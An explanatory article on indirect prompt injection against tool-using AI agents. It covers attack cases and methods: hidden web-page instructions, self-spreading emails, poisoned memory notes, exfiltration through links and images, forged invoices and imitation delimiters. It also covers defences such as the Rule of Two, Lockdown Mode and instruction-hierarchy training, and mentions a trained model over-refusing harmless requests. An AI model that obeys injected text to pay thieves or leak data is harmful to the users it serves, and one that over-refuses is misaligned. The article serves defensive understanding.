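# Capability, autonomy and resistance to manipulation in tool-using AI agents

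## How a tool-using agent works and how text it reads can take it over

A tool-using agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task by calling tools. A tool might search a mailbox, open a file, load a web page, run code or send a payment. The model reads the result of each call before choosing the next. Much of what it reads comes from people other than its user, and any of them can write text meant to steer it. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

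People who build and use agents want them to be capable, autonomous and robust. Capability is how many of the user's tasks the agent completes correctly. Autonomy is how much it does without a person approving or choosing its steps. Robustness is how well it keeps to the user's wishes when others try to manipulate it. Researchers and companies disagree about whether one agent can have all three properties to a high degree.

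Common definitions of an agent include some autonomy. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), goes further and counts a system as agentic only if people check on it much less often than it acts. This excludes an assistant that waits for a click before every step.

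### The agent loop

The owner of a small firm might give an email assistant access to the company's mailbox, files and bank account, and ask it to "go through today's supplier emails, answer them and pay the invoices that are due". The assistant would then work in a cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, describes this cycle as the core of every AI agent.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, assembles a first input. It opens with the system instructions, in which the developer sets out what the assistant is for, which tools it has and which rules it should keep.
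2. The harness adds the owner's request and sends everything to the model.
3. The model produces either an answer for the owner or a request for a tool call. Here it would ask for the day's messages from suppliers. The model runs nothing itself: the harness picks up the request and executes it.
4. The harness appends the result, here the text of the messages, to the earlier input and queries the model again.
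5. The model produces its next call, perhaps to open an attached invoice. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the owner instead of another call.

OpenAI describes each new query as containing the original prompt plus whatever the tools have returned since. InfoQ's (2026) summary of the same design says the harness also appends the model's own reasoning, typically steps in a plan. So by the time the assistant reaches the fourth email, its input contains the developer's rules, the owner's request, messages from three outside companies and the assistant's own reasoning. What the model writes next depends on all of this text.

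Developers can also put controls in the harness. In Anthropic's own products, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can read a calendar freely but need approval to send an invitation. These settings sit outside the model, so the text of an email cannot change them, but they do not help the model identify the source of the instructions it reads.

### One sequence of tokens

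The harness keeps the parts of the input as separate messages, each labeled with a role: system, user, tool, or assistant for the model's own words. The model, however, receives a single sequence of tokens, which are word fragments. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, explains in its *Chat templates* documentation that a template joins the messages and inserts control tokens to show where each role begins. An older Hugging Face page, *Templates for Chat Models*, adds that language models have no built-in special handling for roles.

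Developers train models to give these markers weight. Under the usual ranking, called the instruction hierarchy, system instructions take priority over the user's, and the model should treat tool results as information, never as instructions. The model learns this ranking in training, and no separate mechanism enforces it. An operating system, by contrast, denies a program access to a protected file whatever the program's text says. In a language model, the marker "this came from a tool" is one more input to the calculation of the next token, alongside the wording of the email, so the model can follow an instruction in the email even when the marker correctly identifies it as tool output.

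Older technologies had the same weakness, and engineers fixed it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a person could operate the switch by whistling into a phone. AT&T fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers stopped it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command.

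It is doubtful that prompt injection can be repaired that way. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it may never be, because a model does not distinguish internally between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The post describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can persuade it to use them.

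In one experiment, writing style outweighed role markers in how a model represented text internally. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activations, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the classifier gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as the user's words. In that last case, the same reasoning scored only 2% as user text.

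That test used one small open model, and a classifier of this kind detects what a model represents without showing that the model acts on it. Two further results give some evidence that it does. When Ye and colleagues rewrote an attack that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping its argument but removing its characteristic style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least confusion about roles to 70% where it found the most. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing defences mostly memorise known patterns of attack. Others believe that better training can make the markers effective, and the disagreement is unresolved.

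### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

People discovered this weakness before tool-using agents were common. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the exploit "prompt injection" because it resembled SQL injection. He hoped at the time that it could be fixed the same way as SQL injection, by having the model accept instructions and data through separate parameters. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

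People soon began to confuse "prompt injection" with "jailbreaking", and Willison (2024) objected. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, distinguish the two by what the attacker is trying to defeat. Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it is possible only if the application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from somebody else.

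Prompt injection is direct when the person using the application writes the hostile text, and indirect when the text is in something the application fetches while working for an innocent user. In the email assistant example, an owner who coaxes the model into writing malware that its maker trained it to refuse is jailbreaking it. An employee who persuades the assistant to ignore the developer's payment limit is injecting directly. A stranger whose email leads the assistant to pay the wrong account is injecting indirectly. Only in this last case is the user the victim of someone with no access to the system.

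Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and showed it working in real products. Their main target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, which could read the page the user had open in the browser. The researchers hid instructions in a page where no human reader would see them, and the assistant followed them for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat's filters blocked requests when a user typed them but let the same requests through when they were inside a page.

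The same team built a mock assistant that could read and send email, look up contacts and store notes. One planted message made the assistant forward that message to everyone in the address book, which would spread the attack to any recipient using a similar assistant. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes, which compromised it again. Attacks on a third target, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, were much less reliable when the planted text was part of a larger program. The mock assistant could reach only prepared content, and these demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

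Tools let a successful prompt injection do more harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, a project that catalogues software vulnerabilities. Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem and said an injection that once produced a bad answer can now set off a chain of real actions.

### Measuring the three properties

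Capability is the simplest to measure. The measure is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes, which is known in benchmarks as benign utility.

Robustness is measured with two figures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent still completes the user's task properly while an attack is present. Utility matters because an attacker may only want to stop the work, and because a defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by making the agent give up as soon as it reads anything unusual.

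An attack success rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If each email has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends a hundred has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and emails are free to send. Real attempts are not independent, so the formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from failures and overestimates it for one who keeps repeating a message the model always resists.

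Autonomy has no standard benchmark, so the best figures come from records of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 past sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750.

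These numbers are imperfect because Claude did the classifying and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work afterwards. Approval is also only one form of supervision. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some who had stopped approving steps were evidently still watching. The share of steps taken without approval is still the most useful measure here, because it measures whether anybody had the chance to stop an action before it happened.

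### How AgentDojo scores one task

Most published figures on capability and robustness together come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank. Each setting has working tools (74 in all) and stored data, such as an inbox or an account balance, that the tools read and change. There are 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases (40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9).

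One of the banking tasks resembles the supplier emails. The user asks the agent to pay a bill stored as a text file, and one of the attacker's possible goals is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. To test the two together, the benchmark inserts the attack at a placeholder, in a place where a third party could realistically have written it and the agent will come across it during the task. Once the agent stops, two short pieces of ordinary code inspect the result. The utility function compares the state of the bank before and after, checks the agent's answer, and returns yes or no on whether the agent did the user's task. The security function checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The two results can combine in four ways.

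| What the agent did | Counts towards utility under attack | Counts towards attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the bill and sent the attacker nothing | Yes | No |
| Paid the bill and also sent money to the attacker | No | Yes |
| Sent money to the attacker and left the bill unpaid | No | Yes |
| Did neither | No | No |

Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code as the judge instead of a second language model because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge. When they try several attacks on one pair, they can count the attack on that pair as successful if any of them works, which approximates an attacker who picks the best available wording.

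The last row of the table needs particular care when reading results, because an agent can land there either by resisting the attack and then mishandling the bill, or by being too weak to do either task. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones fell for the injection but then failed at the attacker's task. A low attack success rate is therefore a good sign only when utility is high. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the benchmark checks whether an agent is capable of each attacker's goal by also giving it that goal as if it were an honest request.

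Attack success rates also varied widely around the average. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacks succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, where outsiders control much of what the tools return. Attacks with one travel goal, which required two unrelated malicious actions, never succeeded.

The benchmark remains in wide use. It has since grown to more than 900 pairs, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. It has two gaps that bear on the three properties. No human approves the agent's actions in the simulation, so every score describes an agent working alone, and AgentDojo cannot show the benefits or drawbacks of a human check. Each task also starts afresh, whereas a real assistant may read planted text one day and act on it days later. For finished products, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that there was no rigorous,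 standardised way to compare agent systems' resistance to prompt injection, since each company tests its own system with its own methods.

### Why the supplier emails are a hard case

The owner's request would be routine for a bookkeeper, but for an agent it combines most of what makes injection dangerous. The assistant's job includes reading the firm's mail, which is untrusted because anyone who knows the address can write to it. It works inside private accounts that hold contracts, prices and correspondence. It also sends replies and moves money, and a payment to a stranger is hard to recover.

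Removing tools that a task does not need helps only when the attack depends on those tools. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defence in which the model picks its tools before it reads anything untrusted. It worked well where the user wanted something read and the attacker wanted something sent. In 17% of their test cases, though, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. Paying invoices is one such task, because the tool that pays the supplier can also pay a thief.

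A second difficulty is that honest emails contain details the owner wants the assistant to act on. A real invoice gives the amount, due date and account number, and a real supplier that changes banks will write to say so. A rule that nothing in an email may influence a payment would therefore block the task along with the attack. An attacker can simply send an invoice in a known supplier's name with a different account number. It arrives by the same route as a real invoice, can look the same, and need not contain anything that resembles a command. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same limit in a milder case, where a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains text that gets it chosen. Even isolating the model's planning from what it reads would not prevent that, because the attack changes only the answer, not the plan.

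The owner can decide how much autonomy to give the assistant, which could ask before every reply and payment, before payments only, or not at all. If it asks about each payment, the owner has to check the account number against a record other than the email, which is most of the work the owner hoped to hand over.

People disagree about whether an assistant can be able to finish this job, work through it unattended and resist manipulation by a stranger's email. Some think an agent can safely combine only two of three things unless a person approves its actions: untrusted content, private data and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls the combination of all three the "lethal trifecta". Others expect that developers can train models to recognise and resist manipulation well enough to be trusted with all three. A third group thinks the model will sometimes fall for an attack,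 so the system around it should be built to prevent a manipulated model from doing serious harm. A fourth would have ordinary code check every action against explicit permissions before it takes effect. A fifth accepts that some risk will remain, as it does with human staff and bank cards, and would manage it through layered defences, monitoring and limits on the possible loss.

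## The view that an agent can have only two of three properties

Security writers often describe an agent developer's choice as picking two properties out of three. Three well-known versions of this idea appeared between June and October 2025. They are easy to confuse, but each has a different set of three properties, and some are much stronger claims than others.

### Fast, smart and secure

In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), the computer security writers Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier state the view most broadly, as a trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." A fast and smart agent is insecure because it acts before anyone can verify what it has read. A smart and secure agent is slow because it has to wait while someone checks everything, and in their view AI cannot do the checking. A secure and fast agent is less capable because it runs on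 a model with deliberately limited abilities.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2026, gives an example of a secure and fast agent. A drive-through restaurant could train its ordering agent narrowly on the language of food orders and have it pass anything else to a manager. Such an agent would serve customers quickly and not hand over the contents of the cash drawer, but it could do little besides take orders.

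Of these properties, "smart" means capability, "secure" means robustness, and "fast" is close to autonomy, because waiting for a check slows the agent down. Speed and autonomy differ when ordinary code does the checking in milliseconds.

The case for the trilemma starts from the lack of any enforced boundary between instructions and data in a model's input. Raghavan and Schneier then consider the usual fixes. Attackers can type the delimiters that developers use to mark off untrusted text, claim a higher rank when developers rank instructions by source, and attack any second model that developers add as a checker. Keeping out all untrusted text would make the agent much less useful, since people want agents that can read the open web and their incoming mail.

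The claim that AI cannot check an agent's inputs is the step most open to challenge. If a checker could do this quickly and reliably, an agent could be fast, smart and secure. A commenter on the October essay raised a different objection, that a system can be more reliable than its parts, because shops and hospitals depend on fallible people and are still fairly reliable. The January essay gives this some support, since it credits procedures, approvals and escalation paths with helping restaurant staff resist fraud.

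### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) makes a narrower argument that covers only data theft. The theft requires an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attacker's instructions arrive in the untrusted content, and the model follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out. If the developer removes any one of the three properties, the theft fails. The argument holds if the model follows such instructions even occasionally.

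External communication includes loading an image from a website or showing a link for the user to click, because the web address can carry stolen data. Willison's example of a single tool with all three properties is GitHub's connector for agents. It could read public bug reports that anyone can file, access private code repositories, and publish material in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code).

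He lists 14 products in which people had found this kind of flaw since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This supports his view that removing a property works better than asking the model to resist manipulation. Users who combine tools from several companies get no such fix, because no vendor controls the combination.

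These cases show that attackers can exploit the combination, but not how much damage criminals have done with it. Willison told *The Economist* in September 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way (reprinted in Willison, 2026, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). He thought the industry might not take the problem seriously until somebody did.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits the lethal trifecta and a similar rule from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

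- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window, so the model's input contains nothing from earlier sessions. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not operate autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

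Changing state means altering something outside the model, for instance by deleting a file or making a payment. In *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) welcomed this addition because his trifecta covers only data theft. The Rule of Two covers the payment to a thief in the supplier email example, which the trifecta misses because the payment need not reveal any private data.

Meta applies the rule to three imaginary agents. A travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's personal details, so it must ask before it books anything and may not open web addresses it has put together itself. A research assistant reads pages and fills in forms anywhere on the web, so it runs in an isolated browser without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent changes a company's production systems without waiting for human approval, so its developers filter what it reads according to who wrote it.

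An agent can also exchange one property for another partway through a session. It might research something on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Meta describes this switch as one-way, which makes sense because any hostile text the agent read on the web is still in its input.

### How the three statements differ

| | The three properties | What the developer gives up | When it applies |
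|---|---|---|---|
| Trilemma | Fast, smart, secure | Autonomy, capability or robustness | Probably for agents built on today's models |
| Lethal trifecta | Private data, untrusted content, external communication | Part of the agent's capability | While no defence stops injection every time |
| Rule of Two | Untrustworthy input, sensitive access, state change or external communication | Part of the agent's capability, or its autonomy | Until models can reliably detect and refuse injection |

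The trilemma concerns capability, autonomy and robustness, all of which a developer wants. The properties in the trifecta and the Rule of Two all belong to capability, because each lets the agent do more work, and the developer gains robustness by giving one up. Autonomy does not appear in the trifecta. Under Meta's rule, an agent that keeps all three properties has to give up autonomy.

The statements can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same agent. A research agent in an isolated browser, with no accounts and no private files, passes both Willison's test and Meta's and is still fast and fairly capable. It could be a counterexample to the trilemma, unless "secure" also means that no web page can mislead the agent into giving a false answer.

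Meta's statement and Willison's are both practical engineering rules. Meta's includes the condition under which developers could drop it. Willison's rests on his observation that nobody yet knows how to prevent injection with complete reliability, and it works because an agent with no private data cannot leak any.

Raghavan and Schneier come closest to claiming that an agent cannot have all three properties, but their wording varies. In October they wrote that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs". In January they called it "an unsolvable problem", but in the same essay they acknowledged that nobody knows whether an LLM can be immune to it, and said only that we "probably" face a trilemma. Neither essay contains a formal proof that a model cannot tell manipulation from a legitimate request.

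### The supplier emails under the Rule of Two

The firm owner's email assistant has all three of Meta's properties. Meta's example, an imaginary "Email-Bot", is simpler and does not handle money, but the changes Meta proposes for it also apply to the owner's assistant.

**Without untrustworthy input.** Email-Bot would read messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. The owner's version might use a list of known suppliers, but it could then no longer answer a new supplier or a known one writing from a new address. A known supplier is still an outsider, and a criminal who breaks into that supplier's mailbox can write from a trusted address. To remove untrustworthy input completely, the owner would have to type in the details of each invoice, and the assistant could not read the emails at all.

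**Without sensitive access**, the assistant would see the new messages but not the older correspondence, the contracts or the bank account. It could answer a general question about opening hours, but it could not confirm that an order had arrived, compare an invoice with the agreed price, or pay anything. The new messages are also partly private, so a careful developer would show the assistant one at a time, so that instructions in one supplier's email could not make it reveal another supplier's prices.

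If the assistant could not change state or communicate externally, it could still read everything, draft every reply and prepare a list of payments. The owner would have to send the replies, make the payments and delete any messages.

Meta also accepts a milder restriction, under which Email-Bot may send messages to trusted recipients without asking. For payments, the equivalent would be ordinary code that releases money only to accounts the firm already has on file. The assistant could then pay most regular invoices unattended, and a payment to a thief's account would fail. However, the assistant could not pay a new supplier or accept a change of bank details. A forged invoice in a real supplier's name could still make the firm overpay that supplier.

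This milder version is probably the most useful to the owner, but it lets the assistant keep a limited form of all three properties instead of strictly two. The assistant's safety therefore depends on how well the limits work. If the owner wants the whole job done without those limits, Meta's rule requires approval of the assistant's actions, which removes much of its autonomy.

### Products that switch a property off

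The clearest commercial example is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT that restricts external communication. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and personal accounts began receiving it in June. With the setting on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

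OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what else users lose. Agent mode stops working, as does deep research, a feature for long investigations. ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis or retrieve images from the web. On personal accounts, the setting also blocks any live access to outside services, or changes made through connected apps, that would conflict with its protections. On larger organisations' accounts, administrators decide which apps stay available.

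OpenAI designed the setting for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users do not need it. Even with it on, hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and cause a wrong answer. Data could also leak through apps that remain switched on. The setting does not affect ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

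Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, approved of Lockdown Mode because ordinary code enforces its restrictions, so an attacker cannot lift them with persuasive text. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief. OpenAI comes close to conceding this, since it now puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some network features because the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address those features' risks.

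OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode that removes private access instead, so the agent browses without the user's credentials. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended this mode for any task that does not need the user's accounts. Stuckey considered it generally safer to have the agent fill a shopping cart than to tell it to "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed", which is almost exactly what the firm's owner wants it to do.

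Other products keep all three properties but restrict one of them, and researchers have repeatedly found gaps in these restrictions. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, to prevent attackers from making Claude put private data in an address. But the tool also followed links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul made a site on which Claude's choice of links spelled out the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links, as Willison reported in July 2026.

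He describes similar failures in two office agents. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own, and researchers showed that the agent could upload a victim's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, and images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the messages. A partial restriction protects the user only if its designers have found every way the agent can send data out.

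### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram showed three overlapping circles. It labelled the centre "Danger" and each overlap of two circles "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison praised the rule, then objected to the "Safe" label. He wrote that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do damage even without access to private systems or sensitive data.

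Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it is private. An agent without B can write to and communicate with any system that doesn't matter to the user's security. It might work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything else. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg's answer deals with the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. If B covers every system where an attack could do serious harm, an agent without B is harmless almost by definition. The developer has to know in advance which systems B covers, including the ones that matter only because something else depends on them.

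An agent that can read everything but change nothing can still mislead its user. Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer among the outcomes its rule does not prevent. For example, the owner's assistant might put a thief's account number on its list of payments, and the owner might then pay the thief.

Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, said in June 2026 that researchers had shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he considered the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful for limiting damage but not complete defences. He also warned that lists of pre-approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed.

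### Untrusted content that outlasts the session

An attack on Cline, a coding agent, shows the risk of letting a restricted agent share storage with something more powerful. Cline's developers used a second AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, but it had no access to important secrets such as the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. On its own, this agent appeared to follow the Rule of Two.

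Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a report's title could make this agent run an attacker's program. The program could then plant files in a cache, a store of reusable files that the nightly release process also loaded. That process did have the publishing credentials, so the attacker could steal them. Cline did not act promptly on Khan's warning, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of Cline. Willison notes that the altered version did nothing worse than install OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

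Agents with long-term memory create a similar link between sessions by design. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that many of these agents use a model to condense what they have read into short notes. Condensing can remove suspicious wording and the record of who wrote it, but keep the part that will trigger an action. In a later task, the agent may retrieve the note and treat it as part of the user's history or as something the user has already confirmed.

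The owner's assistant could fail in this way. On Monday it reads a thief's email announcing a false new bank account for a supplier, and saves the account number in its notes. On Thursday it starts a fresh session with no access to email. It now appears to have only sensitive access and the ability to act, which Meta's rule permits, but it uses the saved number and pays the thief.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) traces the problem to the model reading all its input as a single token sequence. Web page text that resembles an instruction can cause the agent to save something to memory, and the model cannot reliably tell afterwards where the saved content came from. In tests reported in *AgentCanary* (2026), poisoned memories worked against most of the models, which rarely examined stored notes as carefully as new input. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better. *ASTELD* (2026)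 warns that when an agent can edit its own memory files, as OpenClaw can, an attacker can use those files to make malicious behaviour survive a restart.

A strict reading of the Rule of Two would close this gap. Saving a note changes state, so an agent that has untrustworthy input and sensitive access should not save one. Any session that loads notes based on untrusted content should also count as having untrustworthy input. This reading is very restrictive, because if an assistant remembered anything from an email, every later session that used the memory would count as having untrustworthy input. Raghavan and Schneier describe the same dilemma, in which a summary of the conversation keeps the injection but clearing everything loses the context.

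### Is a 99% defence good enough?

Willison argues in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"* that a defence that catches 99% of attacks is not good enough for application security, so it would not let developers avoid these restrictions. An attacker will look for the remaining 1% and find it. He was responding to an article in *The Economist* that compared language models to the unreliable iron of Victorian England, which engineers handled by overbuilding. He mostly accepts the comparison for software built on language models, but not for security. Unlike a flaw in iron, an attacker searches for the least protected point and can reuse any method that works.

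One objection to this view is that limiting an agent also makes it less useful. An assistant that cannot pay invoices, for example, would do only half of what the firm's owner needs. Willison himself said in a 2025 talk that he got "enormous value" from coding agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he also worried deeply about the risks. Meta acknowledges that some highly sought-after uses will not fit its rule easily, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

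The 99% argument is more convincing when a failure does more harm. It is strongest where attackers can try as often as they like and one success does irreversible damage, as when an agent makes bank transfers in response to emails. It is much weaker for an agent that drafts replies for a person to read, where a 1% failure rate may be preferable to giving up the agent.

Recent tests have also cast doubt on Willison's position. In June 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval reported that about 2,000 people had tried 6,000 times to extract a secret from his email assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and that every attempt had failed. In August Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models in Claude Code with an automatic check on the agent's actions. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should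 have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Even when every attack fails, tests of this size cannot rule out a low success rate. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to work, 720 failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% per attempt, and 6,000 failures with a rate of up to about 0.05%. These limits do not apply to an attacker with a better method than the testers'. Willison accepted that training had made attacks much harder, but he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. He still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

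Later that August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80% of the time against the same Claude Code feature. The attack tricked the agent into running a malicious file that the agent had downloaded. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping credentials out of their reach.

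## The view that models can be trained to resist manipulation

Companies that build models hope that training will eventually make most of these restrictions unnecessary. A competent bookkeeper does not need a supervisor to tell her to ignore a stranger's letter instructing her to empty the company's account. On this view, an agent should also be able to ignore such instructions on its own. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) sets the goal of an agent that people can trust as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". In a post about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes a future in which agents handle high-value tasks without significant risk from prompt injection.

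If the model itself resists manipulation, the agent can keep its tools and its access to private data, so it loses no capability. It also keeps its autonomy, because nobody has to approve its steps. Changes in the attacks are another reason to rely on the model's judgement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will miss a plausible story, but a capable model may understand the task well enough to notice that the story makes no sense.

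### Ranking the sources of instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of system, user and tool messages, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking.

A ranking does not settle what to do with a lower-ranked instruction, since many of them are harmless. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, it should switch to Spanish. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should not. Wallace and colleagues call these instructions aligned and misaligned, and they made different training data for each:

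- For aligned instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish and split it into pieces. They placed the pieces at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request from the top.
- For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. To produce examples for web browsing, they rewarded a second model for inserting instructions into search results that confused the first.

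Robustness rose by up to 63% in tests. It also rose against injections through non-browser tools, which were deliberately left out of the training data.

A model can score well in this kind of training by learning a cruder rule, such as refusing whatever looks like an attack. The trained model showed some sign of this, doing worse on harmless requests written to resemble jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues also simplified the problem by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That would be too strict for the email assistant, since a real supplier may ask the firm to quote a reference number with its payment.

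A later OpenAI project states the ranking as a rule that allows for such requests. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at rank *i*. Working down from the system message, the rule is:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

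Each rank can further narrow the choice of replies, but the model ignores an instruction if none of the remaining replies could satisfy it. The supplier's reference number passes this test. Taken literally, however, the rule also allows anything an attacker asks for that no higher rank has excluded, so a lot depends on how fully the owner and the developer have said what they want.

Other researchers have tried to make the ranking more precise. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models to reason, before they answer, about how system and user instructions relate. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

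All of this relies on the harness attaching the right role to each piece of text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect the ranking gives more weight to any text marked as privileged. If the harness mislabels an attacker's email as the user's words, the training makes the model more likely to follow it.

### StruQ and reserved delimiters

Another line of work began slightly earlier at UC Berkeley. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give language models an equivalent of the parameterised queries that stopped SQL injection. The application supplies its instruction and its data separately. A front-end program joins them with delimiters made of reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data, so an outsider cannot forge the exact boundary. The front end is ordinary code and does not depend on the model's judgement.

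The model still has to learn what the boundary means. The researchers left half of their training examples unchanged. In most of the others, they inserted a second instruction, taken from another example, into the data. Sometimes they put a fake answer and imitation delimiters before it to make the original task look finished. The correct output was always the answer to the original instruction.

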